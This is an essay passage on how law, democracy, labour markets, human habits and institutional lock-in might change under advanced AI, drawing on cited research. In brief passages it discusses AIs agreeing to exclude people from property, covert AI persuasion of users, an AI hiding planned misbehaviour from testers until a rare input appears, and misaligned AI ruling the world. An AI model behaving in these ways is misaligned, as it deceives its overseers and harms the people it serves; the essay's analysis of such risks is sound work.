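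But people would need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people may keep a comparative advantage for longer than many expect. Even if AIs were better at every task, their time might be so valuable that they would pay people to do the less important ones. Kulveit replies to such arguments that a busy AI can start another copy of itself. If a copy could do an hour of someone's work for one cent of computing, nobody would pay that person more than a cent. A reader of a forum post about *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. One of the paper's authors replied that much depends on whether people keep an advantage at producing something. Assadi's version of the argument doesn't need human labour. It relies instead on AIs fearing the precedent, and that fear is weak if they can agree to exclude only people.

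The economist Robin Hanson took a similar position to Assadi's in "Prefer Law to Values" (2009). He compared people in a world of far more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so whether the locals respect property matters more to them than whether the locals share their values. Hanson thought people could do well if robots kept the peace with them under the same law the robots used among themselves. Sharing one law would help because AIs could not exclude people without changing rules they relied on themselves. But Edward I excluded a group without disturbing the rest of English land law.

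### How far existing law can stretch

Courts already recognise owners that aren't people. A corporation can hold land, sign contracts and sue in its own name, and it continues when its shareholders die. Salib and Goldstein treat the corporation as the precedent for AI rights because corporations, like AIs, pursue goals that other people may not share. An AI might be able to act through a company without new legislation. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that someone could set up a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions and resign as its only member. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this, and such a company generally dissolves after 90 days without members under a model law that many American states have adopted.

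Companies could keep their legal form and still work very differently. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because directing people is sometimes cheaper than negotiating a price for each task. AI could reduce both costs, so companies might grow enormous or shrink to one owner with a list of contracts.

AI companies would have to change most if their models gained the right to demand wages. Filan suspected that this would amount to a pause in AI development, because nobody would pay to train a model that could keep its earnings. Assadi answered that companies would have a strong incentive to train models to hand back their wages willingly, or that the law could give a company a partial claim on those wages. Filan objected that anyone who could train a model to do that could probably train it to do anything else they wanted. Assadi agreed that property rights would matter much less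 if alignment worked forever, but he expects AIs' values to drift over time.

New technology also makes people fight over things that used to have little value. The economists Martin Beraja and Noam Yuchtman write about these contested inputs, and data is the main current example. ROSS Intelligence, a small company, used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. On September 29, 2026, a US appeals court ruled that this was not fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission. But the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so it is still unsettled whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use (The Rio Times, "Where US Courts Stand on AI Training", 2026). Two judges in California had ruled in favour of AI companies in June 2025, though one said such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic settled separate claims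 over pirated books for $1.5 billion.

Copyright will still exist whichever way the courts decide, but their decisions will determine whether AI companies have to pay writers. The ROSS case also shows how slowly courts answer such questions. Westlaw's owner sued in 2020, and ROSS stopped operating in early 2021, more than five years before the appeal ruling.

Judges or legislators could adapt another old rule to protect people from AIs that are much better at bargaining. In common-law countries, a child can cancel most contracts, because adults could easily take advantage of children. Kulveit suggests that adults might need similar protection from far more capable AIs. This would make it harder for an AI to talk people out of their property. But shops rarely give credit to children, and AIs might be just as reluctant to trade with people who could cancel any agreement. That would weaken the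 incentive for peace that Salib and Goldstein hope to create.

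## Would states and democracies survive if they needed people less?

Courts can protect people only while the government wants them to or can't stop them. Governments have always depended on their people for taxes, soldiers and labour, which has given people some power over them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose this power gradually as AI takes over these roles, even if no AI system tries to seize control. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument.

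### The argument

It has five steps:

1. Governments came to protect their people, and to share power with them, partly because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and workers.
2. AI could do the work, generate the tax revenue and run the security forces.
3. Governments would then have less reason to look after people, and people would have less power to make them.
4. Rivalry between countries would push governments this way, because those that kept people in these roles would fall behind.
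5. Elections and courts might continue, but they would no longer protect anyone.

Drago and Laine suggest tracking this through the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies. In 2022, that share averaged 11.5% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By comparison, oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies provided a similar share, governments would depend much less on what their citizens earn.

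Soldiers and police matter because they can refuse orders. In August 1991, the leaders of a Moscow coup gave up after three days, partly because their troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Automated weapons might have carried out the order, and AI surveillance might have found the protest organisers before a crowd gathered.

In the last step, elections would continue but no longer serve their function. Politicians would still vote on laws, but they might rely on AI systems to recommend and write them and to explain existing laws. Citizens would probably need other AI systems to check these.

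Kulveit and colleagues think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes a similar breakdown of democratic institutions but considers it unlikely, though very serious.

### Did people win the vote because rulers needed them?

Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that Britain's rulers did so mainly to prevent a revolution. Lord Grey, who introduced the 1832 reform, said much the same: "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow."

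Rulers could also have bought off the poor with money, and Acemoglu and Robinson use a model to explain why this might not have been enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poor worker gets 10 a year if the elite shares nothing, 16 if it shares as much as it can, and 14 after a revolution. An elite that stays in power will share only in years when a revolt is possible. If that is one year in five, workers will average 11.2 a year, so they are better off revolting when they can. If they have the vote, they can set taxes themselves and get 16 every year, so they have no reason to revolt. If revolt is possible in four years out of five, the average without the vote rises to 14.8, and the elite can keep power by sharing. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

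If AI policing made revolt impossible, an elite in this model would never share anything. People who already had the vote would keep it, but only because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take it away.

On this account, people's power comes from their ability to revolt, and the unemployed can revolt too. So replacing soldiers and police with AI would be more dangerous than replacing office workers, although workers who can't be replaced also have the power to strike.

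There is fairly good evidence that fear of revolution helped extend the vote. Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, reasoned that a revolution would frighten rulers in nearby countries whose own politics had not caused it. In 12 western European countries between 1820 and 1938, one more revolutionary event abroad raised the share of potential voters who had the vote by just under two percentage points at first, and by about 33 points in the long run. The long-run figure is much less certain because it depends on how much of any change carries over to the following year. The estimate implies about 94%, but at 90% the total would be only about 20 points. News of a revolution may have encouraged reformers as well as frightening rulers, so fear may not explain the whole effect.

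Soldiers, too, may have gained from being needed. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argue that when governments conscripted millions of men, people demanded that the rich also sacrifice something. Michigan Radio reported that the two political scientists studied two centuries of tax data from 20 countries. In the advanced economies that mobilised for the First World War, the top income tax rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63%, according to New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation*. Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, an interview about their research, predicts that such rates won't return, because drones and professional soldiers are more likely than mass armies to fight future wars.

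Taxes clearly rose, but it is less clear why. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) studied up to 18 countries and found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. *The Costs of War* (Tchaouchev, 2025) adds that comparisons between countries can't isolate the reason for the increase. Wartime governments also badly needed money, regardless of what their citizens thought was fair.

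Sometimes people gain no power from being needed as workers. The Black Death killed 30% to 50% of Europe's people, which made the survivors' labour more valuable. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) recounts Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation of what followed. Workers in western Europe gained power and feudalism weakened, but lords in eastern Europe capped wages and serfdom grew stronger. Today, foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, yet they have no say in government. The first step of the argument is therefore only partly right. Useful people have something to bargain with, but they have usually gained rights only where they could also organise or threaten their rulers.

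### What has oil money done to democracy?

Some governments already get much of their income from sources other than their people's work, such as oil. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found, using data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, that oil made countries less democratic. The usual explanation is that a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and reward supporters.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disagreed. Because countries with oil differ from others in many ways, Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, using data that went back to 1800. They did not find that resource wealth made countries more authoritarian. They judged that it had helped or made no difference in 45 of the 53 countries that relied on it most.

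Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-examined the same data. The 53 countries had become slightly more democratic over time, but countries without oil had made much more progress. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil income became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without it became democracies more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as producers, the difference was fivefold. They attribute the change to governments gaining a larger share of oil profits. Foreign companies kept most of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries or forced better terms.

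This supports the argument about AI, since oil seems to have protected dictators only once their governments received the income. By the same logic, much could depend on whether governments tax AI profits heavily or AI companies keep them. If companies kept the money, they could use it to buy political influence.

But oil's effect on democracy may be mostly regional. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that Latin American oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic. They think the curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may even have helped new democracies elsewhere survive.

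Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, offer the most useful way to reconcile these findings. They found that when the price of a country's main export commodity rose, democracies and firmly established autocracies such as Saudi Arabia did not change, but less secure autocracies became harsher. For example, the price of Kazakhstan's main export, oil, doubled in three years, and in 2002 the president imposed strict new rules on political parties. The number of legal parties fell from 19 to eight within a year.

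Oil strengthened the political systems that already existed in Norway and most of the Gulf monarchies. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable civil service when it struck oil in 1969. It put much of the money into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Those Gulf monarchies had ruling families but little modern government before oil, and the families used the money to stay in power.

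Some oil-rich dictators have treated their people much better than others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers spent money on the population because they faced a serious threat of rebellion. An autocrat with a fully automated army might not face such a threat.

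Norway is also less reassuring than it looks, because about 70% of its government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and the government needs Norwegians as teachers, soldiers and tax inspectors. Even Saudi Arabia needs people to run its police. Oil states show what happens when a government has another source of money, but no government has yet been able to do without people altogether.

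### Could people keep their influence?

Voters could act before they lose their power, for instance by giving every citizen a share in AI companies or requiring human officers to approve any use of force at home. Requiring approval would preserve officers' ability to refuse orders, as some did in Moscow in 1991. The rule could apply to the police even if the army needed faster, automated weapons to face a foreign rival.

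Kulveit and colleagues favour limits on what AI systems may decide or own, and taxes on AI revenue, but expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it, and countries without the rule may pull ahead. Paying everyone an income from AI profits would also leave people dependent on the government that sends the payments.

Acting early is still the strongest reply, because governments today need their people for nearly everything. It works best if AI spreads slowly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might well interrupt that progress, since angry voters could elect a government that restricts AI while elections still work. But if AI could replace most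 officials and soldiers within a few years, people might not agree on what to do in time.

Law and custom can also outlast the bargain that produced them. Britain stopped conscripting soldiers in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither country then took away anyone's vote. High taxes on the rich did not last as well. The top American income tax rate was 94% at the end of the Second World War and still 70% in 1980, but had fallen to 28% by 1988.

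Even the right to vote is secure only while people are able to defend it. Most of Louisiana's Black citizens, for example, lost it after 1896. This reply is therefore strong for a few decades in an established democracy that still needs its people in other ways. It is weak where democratic traditions are new or absent, and Laine notes that only about 13% of people live in liberal democracies.

AI could also help citizens watch their governments. In 2016, after about a year's work, several hundred journalists published the Panama Papers, 11.5 million leaked documents about offshore companies. AI could search such an archive much faster, or check every public contract for signs of corruption. Kulveit and colleagues similarly suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep pace with automated institutions.

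Better information helps only if people can act on it. Iceland's prime minister stepped down within days of the Panama Papers' publication, after thousands of people protested. The papers also named close associates of Vladimir Putin, who stayed in power. A government would also have AI, probably with more computing power and access to private data than its citizens. Better information is the weakest of the three replies on its own, but it would make the other two more effective.

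### Borders, rivalry and nuclear deterrence

States might survive as members of the international system even if their citizens lost all influence over them. Territorial sovereignty, a government's recognised right to make the law within its borders, will probably last, at least formally. Conquest of whole countries has been very rare since 1945, though Russia's seizures of Ukrainian land show that borders are less secure than countries' survival. Land would also keep its value, because data centres and power stations need sites.

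The function of sovereignty is more fragile than its form. Nagar and Eaves report that the United States and China have over 80% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. A small country could keep its flag and its seat at the United Nations while a foreign company's AI ran its tax office and hospitals. The company's home government could then threaten to cut off the service. Sovereignty could end entirely if one state's lead in AI let it conquer others easily, or if companies or AI systems had armed forces that no state could resist.

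Rivalry between states will probably last as long as governments fear one another's AI and can't check what the others are doing. When states fought with mass armies, rivalry gave governments a reason to educate their people and keep them loyal. With automated armies, rivalry would favour governments that spent money on machines instead of on their people. Rivalry could end if one side won, if governments agreed on limits that each could verify, or if AI systems took over on both sides and cooperated.

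In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that rivals restrain each other by threatening sabotage. If one state tried to gain control of the world through AI, others could attack its project with malware or even bomb its data centres. This might slow a race, but it requires each side to know how far the other has got, which is hard because satellite photos of a data centre don't reveal a better algorithm.

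Nuclear deterrence works if a country can still retaliate after a surprise attack. In "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani consider whether AI could prevent retaliation by finding hidden weapons, disrupting the systems that control them or improving missile defences. They think each would be very hard to do well enough.

A calculation shows why. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each. If those chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one submarine survives, and a single submarine could destroy dozens of cities. Even if the attacker had a 99% chance against each, the chance of a survivor would be about 10%. But the chances might not be independent, because one breakthrough in detection could reveal every submarine at once. Britain normally keeps only one on patrol,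 so an attacker would need to find just that one.

Deterrence also requires leaders to care about what an enemy threatens. Today that includes their cities, because leaders depend on the people there for taxes, soldiers and labour. A ruler whose power came from machines might care less about losing those people, in which case rivals would have to threaten the machines instead.

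## Which human needs, limits and habits would remain?

Even if governments came to need people less, people would still need food, sleep and company. This forecast is about as safe as any while people have their present bodies, but it is too general to help a planner much. Narrower claims about human habits would be more useful if true. Researchers have spent decades measuring how long people travel each day and how many relationships they can keep up.

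### An hour of travel a day

In the 1970s the transport researcher Yacov Zahavi compared surveys from cities around the world and found that travellers everywhere seemed to spend a little over an hour a day travelling. When transport got faster, they went further instead of saving time. Marchetti (1994), in *Anthropological Invariants in Travel Behavior*, attributed this to instinct and looked for signs of it in older settlements. Someone who walks at 5 km/h for half an hour each way can reach anywhere within 2.5 km, a circle of about 20 km². The land around a Greek village averages about 22 km². Berlin's radius was 2.5 km in 1800, when most people walked, and grew to about 20 km with the car.

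Some of Marchetti's other evidence is poor. He claimed that no large city before 1800 had walls more than 5 km across, but those of Chang'an, the capital of Tang China, were over 8 km across in both directions. He also noted that even prisoners serving life sentences walk outdoors for an hour a day. That probably has more to do with prison rules, since a 1955 United Nations standard calls for an hour of outdoor exercise.

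The surveys are better evidence, but they support only a loose version of the claim. *Regularities in travel demand and supply* (Schafer, 2000) compared about 30 surveys from more than ten countries and found that travel time was roughly stable. *TTB or Not TTB, that is the Question* (Mokhtarian and Chen, 2004) reviewed more than two dozen studies and concluded that travel time is not constant except, perhaps, when averaged over very large groups. In one comparison of twelve countries, average travel time ranged from 39 to 90 minutes a day. In another study, men with full-time jobs travelled about three times as long as retired women. *Understanding the variability of daily travel-time expenditures using GPS trajectory data* (Gallotti, 2015) found large differences between 24 Italian cities and between groups of drivers in the same city.

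Zahavi also averaged only over people who had made at least one motorised trip that day, because this gave stable results and an average over everybody did not. This can hide large changes in how many people travel. If 80 people in 100 travel for 75 minutes and the rest stay at home, the average for all 100 is 60 minutes. If only 40 travel, still for 75 minutes, the average for all 100 drops to 30, but Zahavi's figure stays at 75.

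Oyelaran and Whitcombe (2026) report in *How Long Is the Journey to Work?* that the average one-way commute in the United States hardly changed between 2019 and 2024, going from 27.6 minutes to 27.2. But the average leaves out people who work from home, whose share of all workers rose from 5.7% to 13.3%.

Minneapolis and St Paul, which Zahavi studied, show how fast daily travel time can change. *Trends in Twin Cities Travel Behavior, 1970–2023* (Levinson, 2026) reports that adults there travelled for 70.5 minutes on a working day in 1970, 90.7 in 2019 and 54.4 in 2023. That year, more than half of employed adults did some work from home on the day of the survey. Survey methods changed a lot after 1970, but the figures for 2019 and 2023 come from the same series.

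If AI did most work, people would probably still travel, but less. Commuting made up only a fifth of the distance the average American travelled in 2022. In Minneapolis and St Paul, adults without jobs travelled for 27 minutes a day in 2023, half as long as those who had worked that day. A planner could reasonably expect a country's average daily travel time to stay between about 20 and 90 minutes. That range is enough to judge whether people will still want roads, but too wide to decide how many lanes to build.

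### About 150 relationships

In 1992 Robin Dunbar, who studies the evolution of social behaviour, plotted the group sizes of monkeys and apes against the relative size of their neocortex, the outer part of the brain. He extended the line to humans and got a group size of about 150. Sweden's tax authority later reorganised its offices to stay within that number.

*Structure and function in human and primate social networks* (Dunbar, 2020) collects later counts that seem to agree. Christmas card lists covered 154 people on average, and mobile phone users in Europe had about 134 contacts. Averages across the studies range from 78 to 250.

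Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the calculation with more data and with methods that account for the similarity of closely related species. Their estimates ranged from 16 to 109, depending on the method, and the 95% confidence intervals reached as low as 2 and as high as 520. They concluded that nobody can derive a limit on the size of human groups this way.

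Dunbar replied in The Conversation that his critics had fitted the wrong kind of line. The slope of an ordinary regression line is r × (s₂/s₁), where r is the correlation between brain size and group size, and s₁ and s₂ are their respective spreads. Dunbar leaves out r, which makes the line steeper whenever the correlation is imperfect. On the same data, the ordinary line predicts a group of 71 and his predicts 158. His defence is weak, because ordinary regression is the standard way to predict one quantity from another, and a steeper line doesn't make the prediction more certain. Lind and Lindenfors added, also in The Conversation, that the link between brain size and group size can disappear when researchers account for other facts about a species, and that diet may predict brain size better than group size does.

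Counts of real social networks depend on what counts as a relationship, though not on a fitted line. In 2001, Christopher McCarty and colleagues estimated that Americans knew about 290 people on average.

Some limit must still exist, because friendship takes time. If each friend needed two hours a month, 150 friends would take ten hours a day. AI couldn't attend a friend's wedding for someone, but it could help them remember names and birthdays, and it could give them more free time. Someone who no longer had to work 40 hours a week would gain about 170 hours a month, enough for 85 more friends at that rate, provided the friends were free too. So even if the limit is about 150 today, it could rise if people stopped working.

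### What abundance can't supply

Attention is limited in the same way as time. AI could make a thousand times as many films as studios do now, but nobody could watch more than a few a day. People also can't, on average, receive more undivided attention from each other than they give. AI companions could add to the supply, but only for people who accept them as a substitute.

Positional goods are goods whose value depends on other people not having them. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Donald Hirsch recalls in *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on* that the book covered things that are scarce by nature or by social arrangement, and things that crowding spoils. The book's chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* argues that no amount of growth can satisfy desires for distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership.

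Suppose a bay has room for 100 houses, and the 100 richest of 1,000 families live in them. If AI makes every family ten times as rich, they can all bid ten times as much, so the price of each house rises tenfold and the same 100 families keep the houses.

Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, objected that Hirsch had treated growth as nothing more than inflation in the price of positional goods. The objection is partly fair, since an antibiotic cures an infection just as well when everybody can afford it. But once people have enough medicine and food, a larger share of what they still want could be positional.

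People may also value a thing more just because others can't have it. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment by the economists Alex Imas and Kristof Madarasz in which people would pay about twice as much for the same good when they learned that a random group of others could not buy it. In follow-up work by Imas and Graelin Mandel, this premium was much smaller if AI had helped make the product, because people assumed AI could easily make more. This kind of scarcity could persist through almost any amount of automation.

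### Why haircuts get dearer

The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s why some services become more expensive as an economy grows, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. In a simple example, an economy makes only chairs and haircuts, and people always want equal numbers of both. Anyone can do either job, so both pay the same wage. Then a machine makes chair-makers ten times as productive.

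| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs made in an hour | 1 | 10 |
| Haircuts given in an hour | 1 | 1 |
| Price of a haircut, in chairs | 1 | 10 |
| Share of working hours spent on haircuts | 50% | 91% |
| Output from 100 hours of work | 50 of each | 91 of each |

A haircut now costs ten chairs because a barber could instead make ten chairs an hour. People get 82% more of everything, the same increase as in the weak-link model of growth, but nearly everyone now works as a barber and haircuts take up 91% of spending.

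Economists often cite this effect as a reason to expect plenty of human work after AI. If machines make most things cheap, spending shifts to whatever still needs a person. This argument holds only if services like haircuts still need a person. If a robot could give a haircut for the price of the electricity, barbers would have to match that price.

### Would anyone miss human workers?

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computing power keeps growing and AI can do any work given enough of it. He divides work into two kinds. The economy can't keep growing without ever more bottleneck work, such as producing energy, advancing science or maintaining infrastructure. It can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, which might include hospitality, crafts and live performance.

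In this model, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, because otherwise the roughly fixed number of people would limit the economy's growth. People may still do some of this work alongside the computers. They may also be the only ones doing some supplementary work, because the computing power is worth more elsewhere.

Wages then depend on the cost of computing. If it takes $30 of computing to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, no employer will pay a bookkeeper more than $30 an hour. Wages don't fall to zero, because computing power always has some other valuable use. But they stop rising with the economy. If H is the amount of computing needed to replace all human work and Q is the amount that exists, then

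labour's share of income ≤ H / (Q + H)

Workers get at most half of all income when Q equals H, and at most 1% when Q is 99 times H. Restrepo points out that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his model hardly anyone would notice.

His figures give a rough idea of how long this might take. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers together at about 10²¹. Eight billion brains would then have between 80,000 and 8 million times the computing power of today's computers. If computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, the recent rate for AI chips, it would match all those brains in about 9 to 13 years. This estimate is very rough, because AI may need much less computing than a brain to do a particular job, just as a pocket calculator needs very little to do arithmetic.

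Restrepo also shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and carry on working as they do now. But they would need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid them for both. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if they do, though he expects AI to make land and energy more plentiful. The result also covers only total wages. If new methods arrive suddenly, pay in a particular occupation could drop overnight when AI becomes able to do the last part of the job.

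The main objection is that people want some work done by a person. Restrepo answers by imagining an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly and is available at any hour. He doubts that many patients would insist on a human. He may be right about therapy, where patients mostly want to get better. But people still pay to watch grandmasters play chess, decades after computers became much better at it.

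On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas used the term "relational sector" for goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. His essay *What will be scarce?* opens with Starbucks, which has rolled back some automation and hired more baristas per shop after finding that small touches such as handwritten notes on cups made customers stay longer.

A lot depends on whether people would accept a substitute for human work if it were cheap enough. If they always spent 10% of their income on work that only humans could do, labour's share could never fall below 10%, and wages would rise with the economy as they did for the barbers. If they would switch once the AI version was, say, half the price, Restrepo's conclusion would hold. The experiments by Imas and his colleagues suggest that people will pay extra for human work, but not that they would pay any price.

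In "Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work" (2022), Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs also expect that intelligent machines could push wages down. They argue that a government trying to maximise total well-being would phase out work gradually, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs. Others could keep working for the structure and purpose it gives them, with an income from another source. In Restrepo's model, work stays human where replacing people would waste computing power, so a more efficient AI method could end that work. It wouldn't end work that customers want a person to do, or that people do because they enjoy it.

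### Jobs that the law reserves for people

Laws also reserve some jobs for people, whatever customers want. In most places, only licensed professionals may prescribe medicine, and only people may serve on a jury or be elected to parliament.

Rules that exist to ensure competence are the easiest to loosen, since the reason for them weakens as AI improves. Utah is loosening its rules on prescriptions in stages. The state had already let one company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications. On October 5, 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions, without a doctor's visit, from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. A physician must approve each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, according to Becker's Hospital Review ("Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions," 2026). The physician then reviews each decision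 afterwards until the 500th patient, and only a weekly sample after that.

A rule like this can stay in force while employing very few people. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week and a doctor checked 50 of them, a human would still supervise the system, but no doctor would have looked at 95% of the prescriptions. Doctors' organisations may resist this, as they resisted letting nurse practitioners prescribe independently, which more than half of American states now allow.

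Juries and elections exist partly so that citizens make the decisions, whether or not they are the most skilled decision-makers. A defendant might reject an AI jury, even one that made fewer mistakes than a human jury, because they believe fellow citizens should decide who goes to prison. Rules requiring human jurors and voters could last as long as people care about who decides and have enough political power to keep those rules.

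### Could AI change what people want?

All of these forecasts assume that people's preferences stay roughly the same, but AI might change those preferences. A company that sells AI therapists, for instance, would profit from convincing people that they don't need a human one.

The evidence on AI persuasion is mixed. The fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues shows that AI can change what people do with their money. In "Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views" (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a slower method on 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, it moved opinion by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

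This is reassuring about hidden influence, at least over two months, but not about open argument. Both experiments also dealt with fairly shallow preferences. An opinion on economic policy is much easier to change than a wish for friends or respect, and neither experiment tested whether AI could change such wishes.

Changes to people's bodies could alter even basic needs. The drug semaglutide already weakens hunger. In a large trial published in 2021, people who took it lost about 15% of their body weight in 68 weeks, compared with about 2% for those on a placebo. The need for sleep varies with people's genes. In 2009, researchers described a mother and daughter with a rare mutation who slept about six and a quarter hours a night, while relatives without it slept about eight. If AI speeds up biological research, people may be able to choose such traits, and a need that has lasted throughout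 human history could become optional within a generation.

Digital minds could change the average needs and preferences of the population even if those of humans stayed the same. If people created minds that ran on computers and had wants of their own, those minds might not need to sleep or commute. One that thought ten times as fast as a human would experience each day as ten days. If there were nine digital minds for every biological human, they would account for most of what "people" wanted.

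## Could AI make institutions last longer than ever before?

Digital minds would not have to age or die, and their owners could copy them exactly. A government could use such minds to protect an institution from most of what has ended institutions in the past. So although AI may destroy some institutions, it may make others last far longer than any before them.

### Why rulers have failed to make things last

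Adolf Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) lists outside interference as one of the main reasons states have changed against their rulers' wishes. Outsiders can also cause change without fighting. Japan had almost given up guns until American warships arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier.

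Rulers also die, and their successors have ideas of their own. Caplan thinks such successions were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both may be right, because most dictators lose power before they grow old, but Stalin and Mao died in office and their successors changed course.

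Subordinates can disobey, as troops in Moscow did in 1991. New technology can also spread new values, as printing helped to spread Protestantism. Karnofsky adds in *Weak point in “most important century”* that no government has been able to monitor everything its people do. Many governments have also wanted to improve their society rather than keep it unchanged.

### What counts as lock-in

Lock-in is a sharp and lasting reduction in the range of ways some feature of the future could turn out. Finnveden and colleagues prefer this kind of definition to the philosopher Toby Ord's, in which lock-in makes key aspects of civilisation almost impossible to change. Suppose a king's AI ministers could abolish the monarchy at any time but were designed never to want to. It is unclear whether change is "impossible" here, but it clearly will not happen.

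They worry most about global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Visible institutions could still change a great deal. If one country gained permanent control of the world, it might rewrite its laws many times, but the future would still differ from one in which its rival had won. Human extinction is also a form of lock-in.

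### Removing the causes one at a time

An institution whose risk of ending is the same every year has an even chance of lasting a million years if that risk is about one in 1.4 million. For written constitutions, the yearly risk has been roughly one in 25 or 30. Removing most of the causes wouldn't be enough. If AI eliminated all but one, and that one had a 0.1% chance of ending the institution each year, the institution would still have only an even chance of lasting about 700 years.

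*AGI and Lock-in* goes through the reasons institutions don't last, assuming AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. The first problem is recording what the institution is for. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology, and they didn't write down enough for us to work it out. A future institution could preserve its goal by storing a whole mind, either a copy of a human one or an AI system that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders.

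Computers can then protect that record from accidental damage by keeping several copies and using the version that most of them agree on. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of 11 is wrong less than one time in two billion. This works only if the copies fail independently. Storing copies far apart can keep one earthquake from destroying them all, but an argument that leads one copy of a mind to abandon its goals might have the same effect on every other copy.

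Error correction also can't stop changes that come from learning. An AI system has to learn about the world to be useful, and its values may shift as it does. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting most systems to a state the institution has tested. If a system needs long experience, less experienced copies would supervise it and could block anything catastrophic. For important decisions, the institution could run several copies of the original mind, explain the situation to each in a different way and compare their answers.

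Testing could miss an AI system that plans to misbehave only when it sees an input its testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. The institution would then have to supervise the system whenever such an input appeared, or read its intentions from its internal workings.

If AI systems with the right goals did all the essential work, the institution would no longer depend on human soldiers and officials. It could also use AI to watch everyone else. In 2022, renting eight chips with roughly the combined computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Using one such set to watch each of eight billion people day and night would have cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. A hundredfold fall would reduce the cost to about 7% of 2022 output. Finnveden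 and colleagues think that much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for uncontrolled parts of space.

### How much the argument assumes

All of this requires people to solve alignment, which they haven't yet done. Finnveden and colleagues think a fairly easy version of the solution would be enough for lock-in. The AI systems would not have to be smarter than people, and they could be slow and expensive to check, because a dominant institution could ban faster rivals. If alignment fails altogether, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to rule the world, so ordinary human politics would not continue either.

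The other large assumption is that a "dominant institution" exists, one with uncontested military and economic power. The paper argues that such an institution could keep its position, but does not show how one would arise, beyond supposing that a large majority of the world's powers might agree to create it.

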